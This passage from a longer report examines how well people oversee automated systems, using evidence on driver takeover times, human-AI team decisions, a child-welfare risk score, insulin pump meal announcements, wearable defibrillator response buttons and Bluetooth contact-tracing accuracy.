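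Drivers also need time to avoid the obstacle after they start to steer. In a different experiment, drivers had to take over at least four seconds before reaching the hazard to keep collisions below the rate the researchers had set. A seven-second warning would then leave three seconds to take over, and about 63% of the drivers in heavy traffic would need longer. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments, but it suggests that seven seconds can be too short even for attentive drivers.

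Researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that these budgets exceeded the measured takeover times by an average of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time in those studies. But drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a margin.

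Takeovers in real cars can look quicker. Four manufacturers recorded 1,143 of them, with an average time of 1.14 seconds, although the averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Test drivers are probably watching the road for such events, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer watching a film would take over.

Better alerts shorten takeover time, but estimates of the effect vary widely. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that takeover alerts shorten the response by 64.7% and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, by 14.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute a reduction of only 0.58 seconds to a takeover request, about a fifth of the average takeover time in their analysis. Traffic lengthens the response in one of the two analyses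 and shortens it in the other.

In some experiments, drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Alerts that indicate where the hazard is do not appear to make drivers respond faster, though they might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

### Deciding together

When a person and a machine judge the same case, researchers can compare the pair with each of them working alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 370 such results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or machine alone, whichever was better.

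*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which draws on the same analysis, reports that combinations of a person and an AI gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person alone was better than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. Combinations showed losses on tasks that required a decision and gains on tasks that required people to create something. In a safety system, choosing between acting and waiting is a decision task.

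*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives one example from the pooled experiments, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Out of every hundred cases, people must have spoiled four more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task, someone who overrides such a machine at random corrects 27 wrong answers for every 73 right ones they spoil. If all errors are equally serious, overriding the machine helps only when it is more likely to be wrong than right, so the person needs some way to recognise those cases.

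*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, which might reflect newer systems. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and self-updating meta-analysis from the same group, finds the loss again. Across 171 results, people and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. That range includes the earlier estimate of 0.23, so the new result doesn't establish that the loss has grown.

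Combinations of people and machines still beat people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results, compared with 0.64 in 2024. A company that has only used people can therefore add a machine, see better results, and conclude that the combination works. It would have to test the machine alone to learn whether the people were still helping. The average doesn't show whether people help in a particular system, because about 94% of the variation in comparisons between the combination and the better of the person or machine alone reflects real differences between experiments.

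In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested teams of people and AI on three difficult tasks, using cases unlike those on which the AI was trained. The teams did no better than the AI alone, although people might be expected to help most in such cases. The AI is less reliable on unfamiliar cases, but that alone does not help a person find the right answer.

A 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment. But a blurred scan can lead the radiologist and the AI to the same mistake, just as a faulty sensor can mislead both an operator and an automatic trip that rely on it.

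Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, asked whether people prefer a machine they can correct. In an online experiment with 292 participants, people chose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate human. They chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its answer. But they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were furthest from the truth, and their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Letting people correct the machine made them more willing to use it, which has some value, but that willingness is not evidence of safety.

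### A hotline with a faulty score

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled a faulty machine much better than these experiments suggest. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, using a computer-generated score for the risk to the child. A software fault made the computer display the wrong score for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff had overridden wrong scores more often than correct ones, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval.

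Besides the score, the staff had what the caller had told them, and they could look up records about the family. When a score did not fit what they had heard, they had a specific reason to doubt it. In most of the experiments on combined decisions, by contrast, the person has much the same material as the machine and has to find its errors by being better at the task. The hotline workers were formally approvers, but they could spot the errors because they also had an informant's knowledge.

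The wrong scores came from an accident in a working office and were not randomly assigned, so the calls that received them may have differed from other calls in other ways. Agreement with the correct score also does not prove that a child was safer. Still, the staff were doing their real job and did not know the software was faulty.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that designers usually treat variation in how people work as a liability to control, and overlook that their own procedures and machines depend on it. The hotline is a good example of variation that helped, but the online experiment shows that people can also depart from a machine's advice when they should follow it.

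### Faults that almost never come

Experimenters need enough failures to measure, so their participants may see several in an afternoon. Real equipment fails far less often. If a gauge fails once in ten years and an operator is on duty a fifth of the time, that operator will encounter a failure about once in fifty years. Parasuraman and colleagues saw detection fall within 20 minutes, but no laboratory can reproduce the effect of a decade of correct readings on a person's attention. Participants may also suspect that something is about to go wrong, which makes them more watchful than an operator on an ordinary night shift.

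Other differences favour the operator. Operators have trained on their own plant and know how it behaves, while many participants are students who learned the task that morning. Operators' mistakes also have real consequences, whereas Zhang and colleagues note that drivers in a simulator may feel little danger and so have less reason to hurry. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out. Laboratory results are therefore better for choosing between two designs than for supplying the error rate in a reliability calculation.

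The experiments also leave some doubt about how much training can help. People take over about a second faster when they have practised the same takeover, and those who experience an automation failure during training behave differently with the automation afterwards. None of the 18 experiments on degrees of automation used such training, so they may overstate how badly a well-prepared operator would cope. But practising the response to an expected failure may do little to help people notice an unexpected one.

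Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to a machine, because operators would stop trusting it. Her warning predates the 1993 experiment, which might tempt a designer to vary a machine's reliability on purpose. She suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or time on a simulator if manual control would be unsafe. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and she found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

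Designers can also make failures easier to see. An automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault, such as a leak, and so hide it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes and fail obviously, and that displays show the target value beside the actual one. If people must check a computer's individual decisions, the computer should use a method and pace they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

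None of this helps with a failure that develops without warning within a few seconds. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to such failures, whatever it cost. She thought engineers should not build the process if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

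## Clinical studies of devices that ask the patient: insulin pumps and wearable defibrillators

Unlike most participants in the experiments on checking machines, a patient with an automated insulin pump has information the machine lacks, because the patient knows when a meal is about to start. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and a controller adjusts the pump every few minutes based on the sensor's readings.

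The same insulin pump can run as a fully closed loop, which uses glucose readings alone, or as a hybrid closed loop, in which the patient also announces meals, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate. Researchers can therefore add or remove the patient's input and leave the rest of the system unchanged, which is rarely possible with petrol tanks or motorways.

The patient in these trials is mainly an informant, although on many pumps the patient also starts the mealtime dose. The trials provide little evidence about patients as approvers, because none tested a pump that must wait for permission before each automatic dose, or as supervisors, because none measured how well patients notice a faulty controller.

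### Why a meal is hard to catch

A feedback controller adjusts insulin in response to measured glucose, giving more when glucose is above the target and less when it is below. Some controllers calculate the dose from the current distance from the target, past readings and the rate of change. Others use a mathematical model to predict glucose up to half an hour ahead. Neither kind can respond to an unexpected meal until the readings start to change.

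Feedforward means acting on a known disturbance before it affects the measurement. A meal announcement is feedforward because it lets the insulin start to work while the food is still in the stomach.

Feedback is slow at mealtimes. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind the blood by some minutes, and the controller then needs enough readings to tell a meal from noise. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals and found typical detection times of 25 to 40 minutes. The body then has to absorb the insulin from under the skin, which involves delays of 30 to 100 minutes according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011). Adding the detection and absorption times puts the response about 55 to 140 minutes after the start of the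 meal.

A larger dose given late is a poor remedy, because the pump can't take insulin back. If the insulin is still working after the body has absorbed the food, glucose can fall too low, and the patient may become confused or lose consciousness. High glucose usually causes damage over years, although a long interruption in insulin can be dangerous within hours. An unnecessary dose is therefore often a more urgent danger than a missed one, whereas at the petrol tank a miss was worse. Stopping the pump is only a partly safe state, because insulin already under the skin keeps working.

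### One breakfast, announced and unannounced

*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 adolescents in Catania the same breakfasts with and without a meal announcement. One breakfast was white bread and jam, with about 30 grams of carbohydrate. Each participant ate it three times in each condition, and a computer decided which condition came first.

When the participants announced the breakfast, the pump gave a dose of insulin before they ate. Glucose peaked after about 100 minutes at an average of 171 mg/dL, within the usual target range of 70 to 180. Two hours after the meal it was 18 mg/dL above its starting level, and after four hours it had returned to its starting level.

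Without the announcement, nothing prompted the pump to change its delivery when the meal began. Glucose peaked at an average of 222 mg/dL after about 80 minutes, roughly when a feedback-based response could be expected to start working. It was still 67 mg/dL above its starting level after two hours, but the difference had gone by the fourth hour. Feedback brought glucose back down but could not prevent most of the rise.

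Announcing breakfast also increased the time participants spent with low blood glucose (below 70 mg/dL) from 0.7% of the four hours to 3.0%, or from less than two minutes to about seven.

The pump required participants to enter only carbohydrate, so even a correct announcement could leave out something important. Bread with bresaola, a cured beef, had the same carbohydrate as bread and jam but much more protein. Two hours after an announced meal, glucose was 44 mg/dL above its starting level with bresaola, compared with 18 mg/dL with jam.

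The participants used two kinds of pump. After unannounced meals, the average two-hour rise in glucose was 56 mg/dL with one and 87 mg/dL with the other, but after announced meals the two did about equally well. A better algorithm may partly make up for a missing announcement. However, participants kept their own pumps, which used different sensors, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

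### Weeks without announcements

Longer trials usually measure time in range, the percentage of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) describes CLOSE IT, the largest direct comparison. In the trial, 73 adults announced meals on an open-source system for 12 weeks, then were randomly assigned to continue or stop announcing for another 12 weeks. After adjustment for earlier results, those who stopped spent 2.2 percentage points less time in range than those who continued, or about half an hour less a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7.

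*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) notes that this result met the trial's criterion for being no worse than announcing. But diabetes specialists generally treat a 5-point difference as clinically meaningful, and the interval does not rule out a loss of that size.

A trial of MiniMed's new Vivera algorithm found a larger difference. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 24 adults spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing when they wished. Their time in range fell by 8.5 percentage points, or about two hours a day, when they stopped announcing meals, and announcing at will recovered about a third of the loss. Time below 54 mg/dL, which is seriously low, stayed at 0.2% to 0.3% throughout. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so factors other than announcing may explain some of the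 change. The participants also managed their diabetes unusually well, with about 83% of their time in range before the trial, so they had more room to decline than most patients.

Other trials have tested how precise the announcement needs to be. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery in youth*, Laesser, Piazza and colleagues (2024) had 43 people aged 12 to 20 count carbohydrate for three months and, for another three, choose from four preset meal sizes (snack, small, medium and large) based on what each participant normally ate. A pilot trial with 12 adults compared counting, rough sizes and no announcement, using an insulin that starts to act in about five minutes.

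| Trial | Length of each condition | Carbohydrate counted | Rough size | No announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSE IT, 73 adults | 12 weeks | 69% | | 66% |
| Vivera, 24 adults | 3 weeks | 82.3% | | 73.8% |
| SMASH, 43 young people | 3 months | 70.7% | 69.9% | |
| Faster insulin, 12 adults | 3 weeks | 75.4% | 72.9% | 71.0% |

The average gap between counting carbohydrates and not announcing meals is 3 to 9 percentage points in these trials. Faster insulin did not clearly close the gap in a 12-person pilot, which was too small to settle the question. Comparing percentages between rows would be misleading because the trials used different pumps and different participants.

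Counting carbohydrates exactly adds little benefit over entering a rough meal size. In SMASH, the estimated difference was 0.6 points, and the confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 2.4 points. One reason is that the counts are themselves rough. When Laesser and colleagues showed participants pictures of 16 dishes, the participants' estimates were off by an average of 23 grams, mostly too low, while the average meal they announced during the trial had about 44 grams.

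The bionic pancreas, a commercial system, needs only the patient's body weight to start and makes the dosing decisions itself. The patient reports whether a meal is the usual size for that time of day, larger or smaller. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association* describes 90 people who used it for 13 weeks after 13 weeks of standard care. Their glucose control improved and they spent less time with low glucose, but the study did not compare these rough meal announcements with carbohydrate counting or with no announcements.

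### When the announcement is late, missing or wrong

People in trials know that researchers will look at their data, and many are good at announcing meals, while ordinary users often aren't. Rayhan Lal, a Stanford endocrinologist who has used an open-source system without meal announcements for years, told MedTech Dive that the average person is late with mealtime insulin or misses it. An algorithm that delivers the same dose within 30 minutes could be a big improvement for such users.

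Fully closed loops have worked well for people whose glucose control was poor to begin with. In a crossover trial, 26 adults with type 1 diabetes spent 50% of their time in range with a fully closed loop, compared with 36% when they used a sensor and managed the pump themselves. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes another 26 adults, all on dialysis, who spent 53% of their time in range with a fully closed loop and 38% with conventional treatment. Neither trial included a hybrid loop, so the results show that automation helped these patients, but not whether announcing meals would have helped them more.

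An incorrect announcement can also cause harm. Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate and, without food, lowers glucose by 35 mg/dL. Someone who announces 60 grams but eats only 30 gets three units too many, enough to lower glucose by 105 mg/dL. The pump can compensate by cutting its background delivery, but pumps in SMASH delivered only about 34 units of background insulin a day, or 1.4 an hour, so withholding three units would take about two hours.

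Smaller errors seem manageable. In a short trial of an Omnipod algorithm, participants typically spent no time below 70 mg/dL after a meal, even when the dose was 30% too large. After a missed dose, they spent an average of 10% of the time at or above 250 mg/dL. In this trial, moderately overstating a meal appeared to do less harm than not announcing it.

The Pancreas4ALL study, which Lal and colleagues describe, suggests the opposite about low glucose. Sixteen adolescents at a camp spent three days in each of three conditions: entering carbohydrate, giving a rough meal size, and not announcing meals at all. They spent 1.05% of the time, or about 15 minutes a day, below 54 mg/dL when they entered carbohydrate and none in the other two conditions. With so few people over so few days, one or two nights of low glucose could account for the difference.

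Glucose figures also may not show work that the patient does. If an algorithm gives too much insulin and the patient eats sugar to prevent a low, the figures may still look excellent. Lal wants trials to record when patients do this, so researchers can see whether a more aggressive algorithm has merely replaced one chore with another.

Announcing meals is a burden even when people do it correctly. Laesser and colleagues cite evidence that only 17% of young people with type 1 diabetes meet recommended treatment targets, and they suggest that counting carbohydrates puts some people off automated systems. A patient might reasonably accept half an hour less in the target glucose range each day to stop counting altogether, but two hours less would be harder to accept.

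### Replacing the announcement

Algorithms can try to detect meals from the shape of the glucose curve. In the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed, the algorithms detected a median of 88% of meals (sensitivity), and a median of 93% of detections were real (precision). For someone who eats three meals a day, that would mean a missed meal about every three days and a false detection about every five days. False detections are worrying because the pump may then give insulin when the person hasn't eaten.

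These figures are probably optimistic for daily life, since much of the evidence comes from simulated patients. An accurate detector can also be slow. In one simulation, a very accurate detector gave better glucose control than a hybrid loop, but another study, in which detection took 40 minutes, found worse control than with announced meals.

Companies are now bringing fully closed-loop insulin systems to market, mostly with the option to announce meals. According to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*, European regulators approved CamAPS Liberty in January 2026 for people with type 1 diabetes. It is a mode within an existing hybrid closed-loop app, so users can switch back. In the United States, MiniMed and Insulet have started the large trials they need for approval.

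Patients know about exercise as well as meals, and the sensor measures neither. Lal told MedTech Dive that "fully closed loop" is a misnomer, because someone who goes for a run still has to tell the system to give less insulin. The system in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* still has two optional controls, "Boost" and "Ease Off", that make delivery more or less intense. Patients also have to deal with failed equipment. During the bionic pancreas study, a child developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tubing set that delivers insulin under the skin failed.

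A roadmap published in October 2026 sets a stricter standard. According to Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a fully closed loop must work without compulsory announcements of meals or activity. Even the lowest class requires a system to keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time, and below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time. Spending half the time in that range is roughly equivalent to spending 70% in the wider range, so Vivera's 73.8% without announcements suggests that the glucose target is within reach, at least for people who already manage their diabetes well. The roadmap also requires trials to enrol representative patients and to measure distress and quality of life, which should make it harder for a system to qualify on results from a few enthusiasts on low-carbohydrate diets.

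### A vest that asks whether the patient is awake

The wearable defibrillator needs simpler input from the patient than an insulin pump does. Doctors prescribe it for people who may be at risk of sudden cardiac death for a few weeks or months, for instance after a heart attack. Electrodes in a vest monitor the heart. If the device detects a dangerous rhythm from the lower chambers, it sounds an alarm and then gives a shock unless the patient presses the response buttons.

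In *Clinical outcomes during and after wearable cardioverter defibrillator use in Japanese patients*, most patients had 60 seconds to respond by pressing buttons if the device detected ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that some people can tolerate for a while. They had 25 seconds for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood. Fibrillation makes people unconscious within seconds, so a patient who can press the buttons almost certainly doesn't have it. The patient must keep holding the buttons, and someone who faints will let go.

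The patient can stop a shock, as a supervisor could, but only needs to know their own condition and doesn't have to interpret a heart trace. The vest delivers the shock if the patient doesn't respond, because silence may mean that the patient is unconscious. A vest that needed approval before each shock could not treat an unconscious patient.

Patients often use the buttons correctly. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* covers 781 European patients, of whom 22 used the buttons to hold off shocks in 47 episodes. In 23 episodes, the rhythm came from the upper chambers and did not need a shock from the vest. Two other patients received a shock for such a rhythm, so the buttons prevented 23 of 25 inappropriate shocks. In the remaining 24 episodes, the vest correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, but the patient was still conscious. The vest gave 15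 shocks in total, and without the buttons it might have given about 60.

It is less clear how often the vest prompts patients to respond. In *Outpatient treatment with the wearable cardioverter defibrillator*, 48 of 79 Dutch patients stopped at least one planned shock, compared with fewer than 3% of patients in the European registry. The two studies probably counted different things, since a gap this large is hard to explain by differences between the patients.

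Inappropriate shocks are rare in every large study. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, report that 105 of 19,598 German patients, or 0.5%, received one, while 1.3% received an appropriate shock. *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* found 26 among 6,043 patients. In 13 of those cases, the device misread the signal and the patient did not press the buttons. No study compared vests with and without buttons, so the number of shocks the buttons prevent is an estimate.

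The more serious worry is that a patient might hold off a needed shock. In the VEST trial, Olgin and colleagues assigned 1,524 people to wear the device after a heart attack. Nine died while wearing it, from what reviewers classed as a rhythm disturbance. According to De Sensi and colleagues, four of the nine had received shocks that worked at first, and in the other five the device recorded no rhythm it could have treated. None of these deaths looks like the result of pressing the buttons.

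That is reassuring, but few people used the buttons. Cardiovascular Business reported that 69 patients in VEST held off shocks. Adding the 22 in the European registry gives 91 people, with no known death from using the buttons. By the usual statistical rule for zero events, the true risk could still be as high as about 3% per user.

### Deaths without the vest

Patients failed to wear the vest far more often than they misused the buttons. Only 12 of the 48 people who died in the VEST device group were wearing the vest at the time. Reviewers attributed 25 of the deaths to a rhythm disturbance, and 16 of those patients were not wearing it. About a fifth of the people assigned a vest never put it on or soon stopped using it.

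The trial did not show that prescribing the vest prevents deaths from rhythm disturbances. These deaths occurred in 1.6% of the people assigned a vest and 2.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Role of the Wearable Defibrillator in Newly Diagnosed Heart Failure* reports a second analysis, based on whether people actually wore the vest, in which the rate of these deaths was 57% lower among wearers. But people who keep a heavy vest on day and night may also be healthier, or more careful about taking their medicines, so the vest may account for only part of the difference.

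## Contact-tracing apps: why some builders said people were essential

Contact tracing means finding people who may have caught a disease from an infected person, so that they can stay at home before they infect others. In manual contact tracing, health workers interview the infected person and call each contact. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, governments and companies built phone apps to do some or all of this work. The apps used much the same sensor, a Bluetooth radio, but their builders disagreed about whether a health worker should judge the readings before anyone received a warning.

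### From a radio signal to a warning

A phone with a tracing app broadcasts a short message containing a random-looking identifier. Nearby phones store the identifier along with the time and the strength of the signal. The identifier changes every few minutes, so nobody can follow a phone by listening for the same identifier.

*Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection* (Leith and Farrell, 2020) describes the timing in the system that Apple and Google built. A phone broadcasts about four times a second but listens for others only about every four minutes. Each day it creates a new secret key, from which it derives about 144 identifiers, one for every ten minutes.

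The phone has no direct way to measure distance. It uses attenuation, the strength a signal loses on its way, as a rough substitute, because signals generally weaken as they travel. Attenuation is measured in decibels (dB), and every extra 10 dB means a signal ten times weaker. The app then combines attenuation with time. Health authorities commonly defined a close contact as someone who had spent 15 minutes within two metres of an infected person, and the Swiss app approximated this with a weighted sum. It warned the user if:

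minutes below 50 dB + ½ × minutes between 50 and 55 dB > 15

The app for England and Wales also accounted for how infectious an infected person was likely to be. *Epidemiology of the NHS COVID-19 contact tracing app* (Fraser, Kendall and colleagues, 2023) describes a score that multiplied proximity, duration and infectiousness for each half-hour window. A minute within one metre counted four times as much as a minute at two metres. Meetings from two days before the infected person's first symptoms to three days after counted 2.5 times as much as meetings in the following six days.

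Nothing more happens until a user tests positive and uploads data from the phone, normally with a code from the health authorities to prevent hoaxes. Phones can't detect infections, so every version of the system relies on infected users to report them. The dispute was about who should then judge the encounters.

### Who judges the encounters

Singapore launched TraceTogether, the first national Bluetooth tracing system, in March 2020. In April, its developers at the Government Technology Agency described the underlying protocol in a white paper, *BlueTrace* (Bay, Kek and colleagues, 2020). Under this protocol, users register a phone number, and their phones exchange encrypted identifiers that expire after 15 minutes. Only the health authority has the key that links an identifier to a phone number.

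When a TraceTogether user tests positive, contact tracers ask for the encounters stored on the phone, decrypt them, and filter them by duration and signal strength. They also interview the patient about recent movements and adjust the filter to fit the answers. Then they phone the people they consider at risk. The tracers therefore act as approvers, since no warning goes out without their decision, but they also collect facts from the patient before deciding.

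Apple and Google announced their contact-tracing system on 10 April 2020. According to *Contact Tracing Apps*, a review of such systems, it was opt-in and recorded no locations. In *Do we need a Contact Tracing App?*, Maccari and Cagno describe how it works. An infected user uploads the phone's daily keys to a server, which sends them to every other phone in the system. Each phone regenerates identifiers from the keys and compares them with those it has stored. If a match satisfies the rule in the national app, the phone warns its owner, and no official learns who met whom. Apple and Google let the app's developers choose the rule.

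### The argument for a tracer

Bay and colleagues accepted that tracers, like algorithms, make mistakes. But they argued that a tracer can use information other than proximity, and so can correct errors that an algorithm would repeat in every similar case. A short meeting in an enclosed, unventilated space often counts as close contact even if it falls below the usual limits. Bluetooth data do not include the setting or its ventilation, so somebody has to ask the patient.

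If a patient's close relative has very probably caught the virus, a tracer can also decide to call the relative's own contacts before a test result arrives. This is a weaker argument for a person, because software can trace contacts of contacts too. Tracing them may not be worth doing as a general policy either, since *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control*, a 2021 modelling study that used records of real encounters, found it ineffective. The white paper proposed it only for selected cases, which leaves some room for a tracer's judgement.

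Singapore's tracers had to phone frightened people, explain without revealing the patient's identity how they might have been exposed, and tell them what to do next. During the call, the tracer could also check that an encounter had really happened. Bay and colleagues relied on this check to catch attackers who created false contacts by copying one phone's messages and rebroadcasting them elsewhere.

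Bay and colleagues conceded in the white paper that an automated system "will certainly yield better results than having no system at all". They recommended keeping people in the loop where a competent tracing service with enough capacity already existed. Singapore had one in April 2020, but many countries did not, and even a good service can develop a backlog when cases surge.

Jason Bay, who led the project, was blunter in a blog post that same month. Asked whether any Bluetooth system was ready to replace manual tracing, he wrote that "the answer is, no", as Ng reported in *Tech isn't solution to COVID-19, says Singapore director of contact tracing app*. iTWire quoted another line from the post: "You cannot 'big data' your way out of a 'no data' situation."

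The European Data Protection Board took a similar position. Its *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020) state that apps can support manual tracing but cannot replace it, because a trained tracer can recognise, for instance, that a cashier was wearing protective equipment. Under the guidelines, automated processing alone should not determine what a contact is advised to do next.

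Bay's team had shadowed contact tracers at work, so their account is good evidence that tracers use facts that phones lack. It is much weaker evidence of how much those facts matter. The white paper does not report how often an interview changed a decision or how many hours the interviews took. The team was also defending a system it had already built.

### Ten minutes in a closed room, eight hours through a wall

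Suppose an infected woman spends ten minutes with a colleague in a small, windowless meeting room. Their phones are a metre apart, and the attenuation is 45 dB. Under the Swiss rule the meeting scores 10, below the limit of 15, so the colleague gets no warning.

That night her phone and a neighbour's phone charge on opposite sides of a thin wall, with an attenuation of 53 dB between them for eight hours. Those 480 minutes count at half weight, so the score is 240, which is sixteen times the limit. The app warns the neighbour even though the neighbour has breathed none of her air.

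A tracer who asks where she was at those times can correct both errors. The tracer can lower the duration limit to five minutes for the meeting and ignore the signal from the night. An app developer can't correct them by changing the rule for everybody. A general limit of five minutes would catch the meeting, but it would also catch many harmless encounters in queues and at bus stops, and it would still include the neighbour.

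In the interview, the patient has to remember which room she was in, but she doesn't need to know the names of everyone there, because the phones have logged their presence.

Real cases resemble both missed exposures and false alarms. A choir outbreak in Washington state infected 45 people, and Bay argued that an app with a two-metre limit would not have flagged anyone there. That is probably an overstatement, since singers usually stand close together, but such an app could easily have missed people across the room. Ng described an Israeli woman who reportedly had to quarantine because a tracking system placed her with her partner, though she had only waved to him through his window.

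Brookings' *Contact-tracing apps are not a solution to the COVID-19 crisis*, by a technologist, a law professor and a biologist, warned that people in apartment buildings and crowded neighbourhoods would probably get more false alarms because phones can detect each other through walls. They expected many users to start ignoring the warnings after a few needless quarantines. Manual tracing also causes needless quarantines, but the tracer can talk to the person.

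Most warnings would be false alarms even if phones measured distance perfectly. Maccari and Cagno cite two early studies of close contacts, in which 6.6% of contacts in China and 0.8% in Taiwan had caught the virus. Fraser and colleagues later estimated the chance of transmission at about 1.1% per hour of exposure. Both of the studies' figures came from health authorities' monitoring of contacts, so a tracer's judgement reduces the number of needless quarantines but still leaves many.

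### How well Bluetooth measures distance

Engineers can estimate the distance between two phones with a standard formula:

distance in metres = 10^((signal at 1 metre − received signal) ÷ 10n)

Here n describes how quickly the signal fades with distance, about 2 in open space. Both n and the signal at one metre depend on the phones and the surroundings, so an app has to use assumed values. At 1.5 metres, a one-decibel error shifts the distance estimate by about 20 centimetres.

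Real errors are much larger. Bay and colleagues tested popular phones in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs reflections, and found that transmission power differed between phones by up to 30 dB, a factor of 1,000. By the formula, one phone could seem about 32 times as far away as another in the same place. But phones of the same model differed little, so a table of corrections by model can remove most of this error. Singapore's developers published one.

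Nobody can draw up such a table for the way people hold their phones. Leith and Farrell gave seven volunteers the same model of phone and seated them in a Dublin tram for three 15-minute runs. The volunteers switched seats between runs. Changing the person in a seat often shifted the attenuation by 10 dB in either direction. In open space, a shift of that size would make a phone two metres away appear to be 60 centimetres away or more than six metres away.

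The tram itself caused further trouble, probably because its metal walls, floor and ceiling reflected the signal. When the researchers moved two phones apart along the aisle, attenuation rose up to 1.5 metres, stayed level to 2.5 metres and jumped at 3 metres, where two carriages joined. Beyond that it fell. They then applied the rules of three national apps to 108 pairs of phone positions, about half of them within two metres:

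| App | Pairs within 2 m flagged | Pairs further apart flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss | 0% | 0% |
| German | 9% | 9% |
| Italian | about 50% | about 50% |

(Leith and Farrell's summary gives zero for the German rule, which matches their result for a 15-minute limit. The German app used ten minutes.)

Each rule flagged near and distant passengers equally often, so a warning did not change the probability that two people had been close. The Italian rule looks more sensitive only because it counted nearly every signal the phones could receive. In a second paper with the same main title, Leith and Farrell (2021) reported that the Swiss rule again triggered no warnings on a bus where every pair of passengers sat within two metres for at least 15 minutes.

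The test was small and used only Android phones, and a metal carriage makes radio measurements difficult. Each run also only just reached the 15-minute limit, so longer journeys might have triggered more warnings. Still, people on public transport stand next to strangers they can't name, so the sensor failed in a place where tracers particularly needed it. An interview would not correct this error, because a passenger can tell a tracer that the tram was crowded but not which of the recorded phones was two metres away.

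A tracer also can't correct an encounter that no phone has recorded. In the first version of TraceTogether, an iPhone could hardly detect other phones unless the app was open on the screen, so the developers asked users to leave it open and put the phone face down to save power. *Performance of Digital Contact Tracing Tools for COVID-19 Response in Singapore* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compared the app with a wearable tag at a Singapore hospital. Among 18 doctors over ten days, the app detected none of the contacts in the medical records and the tag detected 96.9%, according to a later review of digital tracing (*Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness of digital...*).

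Other experiments had better results. Maccari and Cagno describe an office trial that detected between 81% and 96% of real interactions. But its 25 participants wore smartwatches, which, unlike phones, aren't carried in bags, and a server processed the data afterwards. Bluetooth can evidently detect nearby people quite well in favourable conditions, but it did badly in the poor conditions of the tram. Before launch, nobody knew how much time a typical user would spend in each kind of condition.

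### The argument from speed

Epidemiologists at Oxford thought the tracers' slowness was a bigger problem than the phones' errors. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (2020), Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues studied 40 pairs of people in which one had infected the other. On average, people infected others 5 days after catching the virus and developed symptoms after 5.5 days. Many people were therefore spreading the virus before they felt ill.

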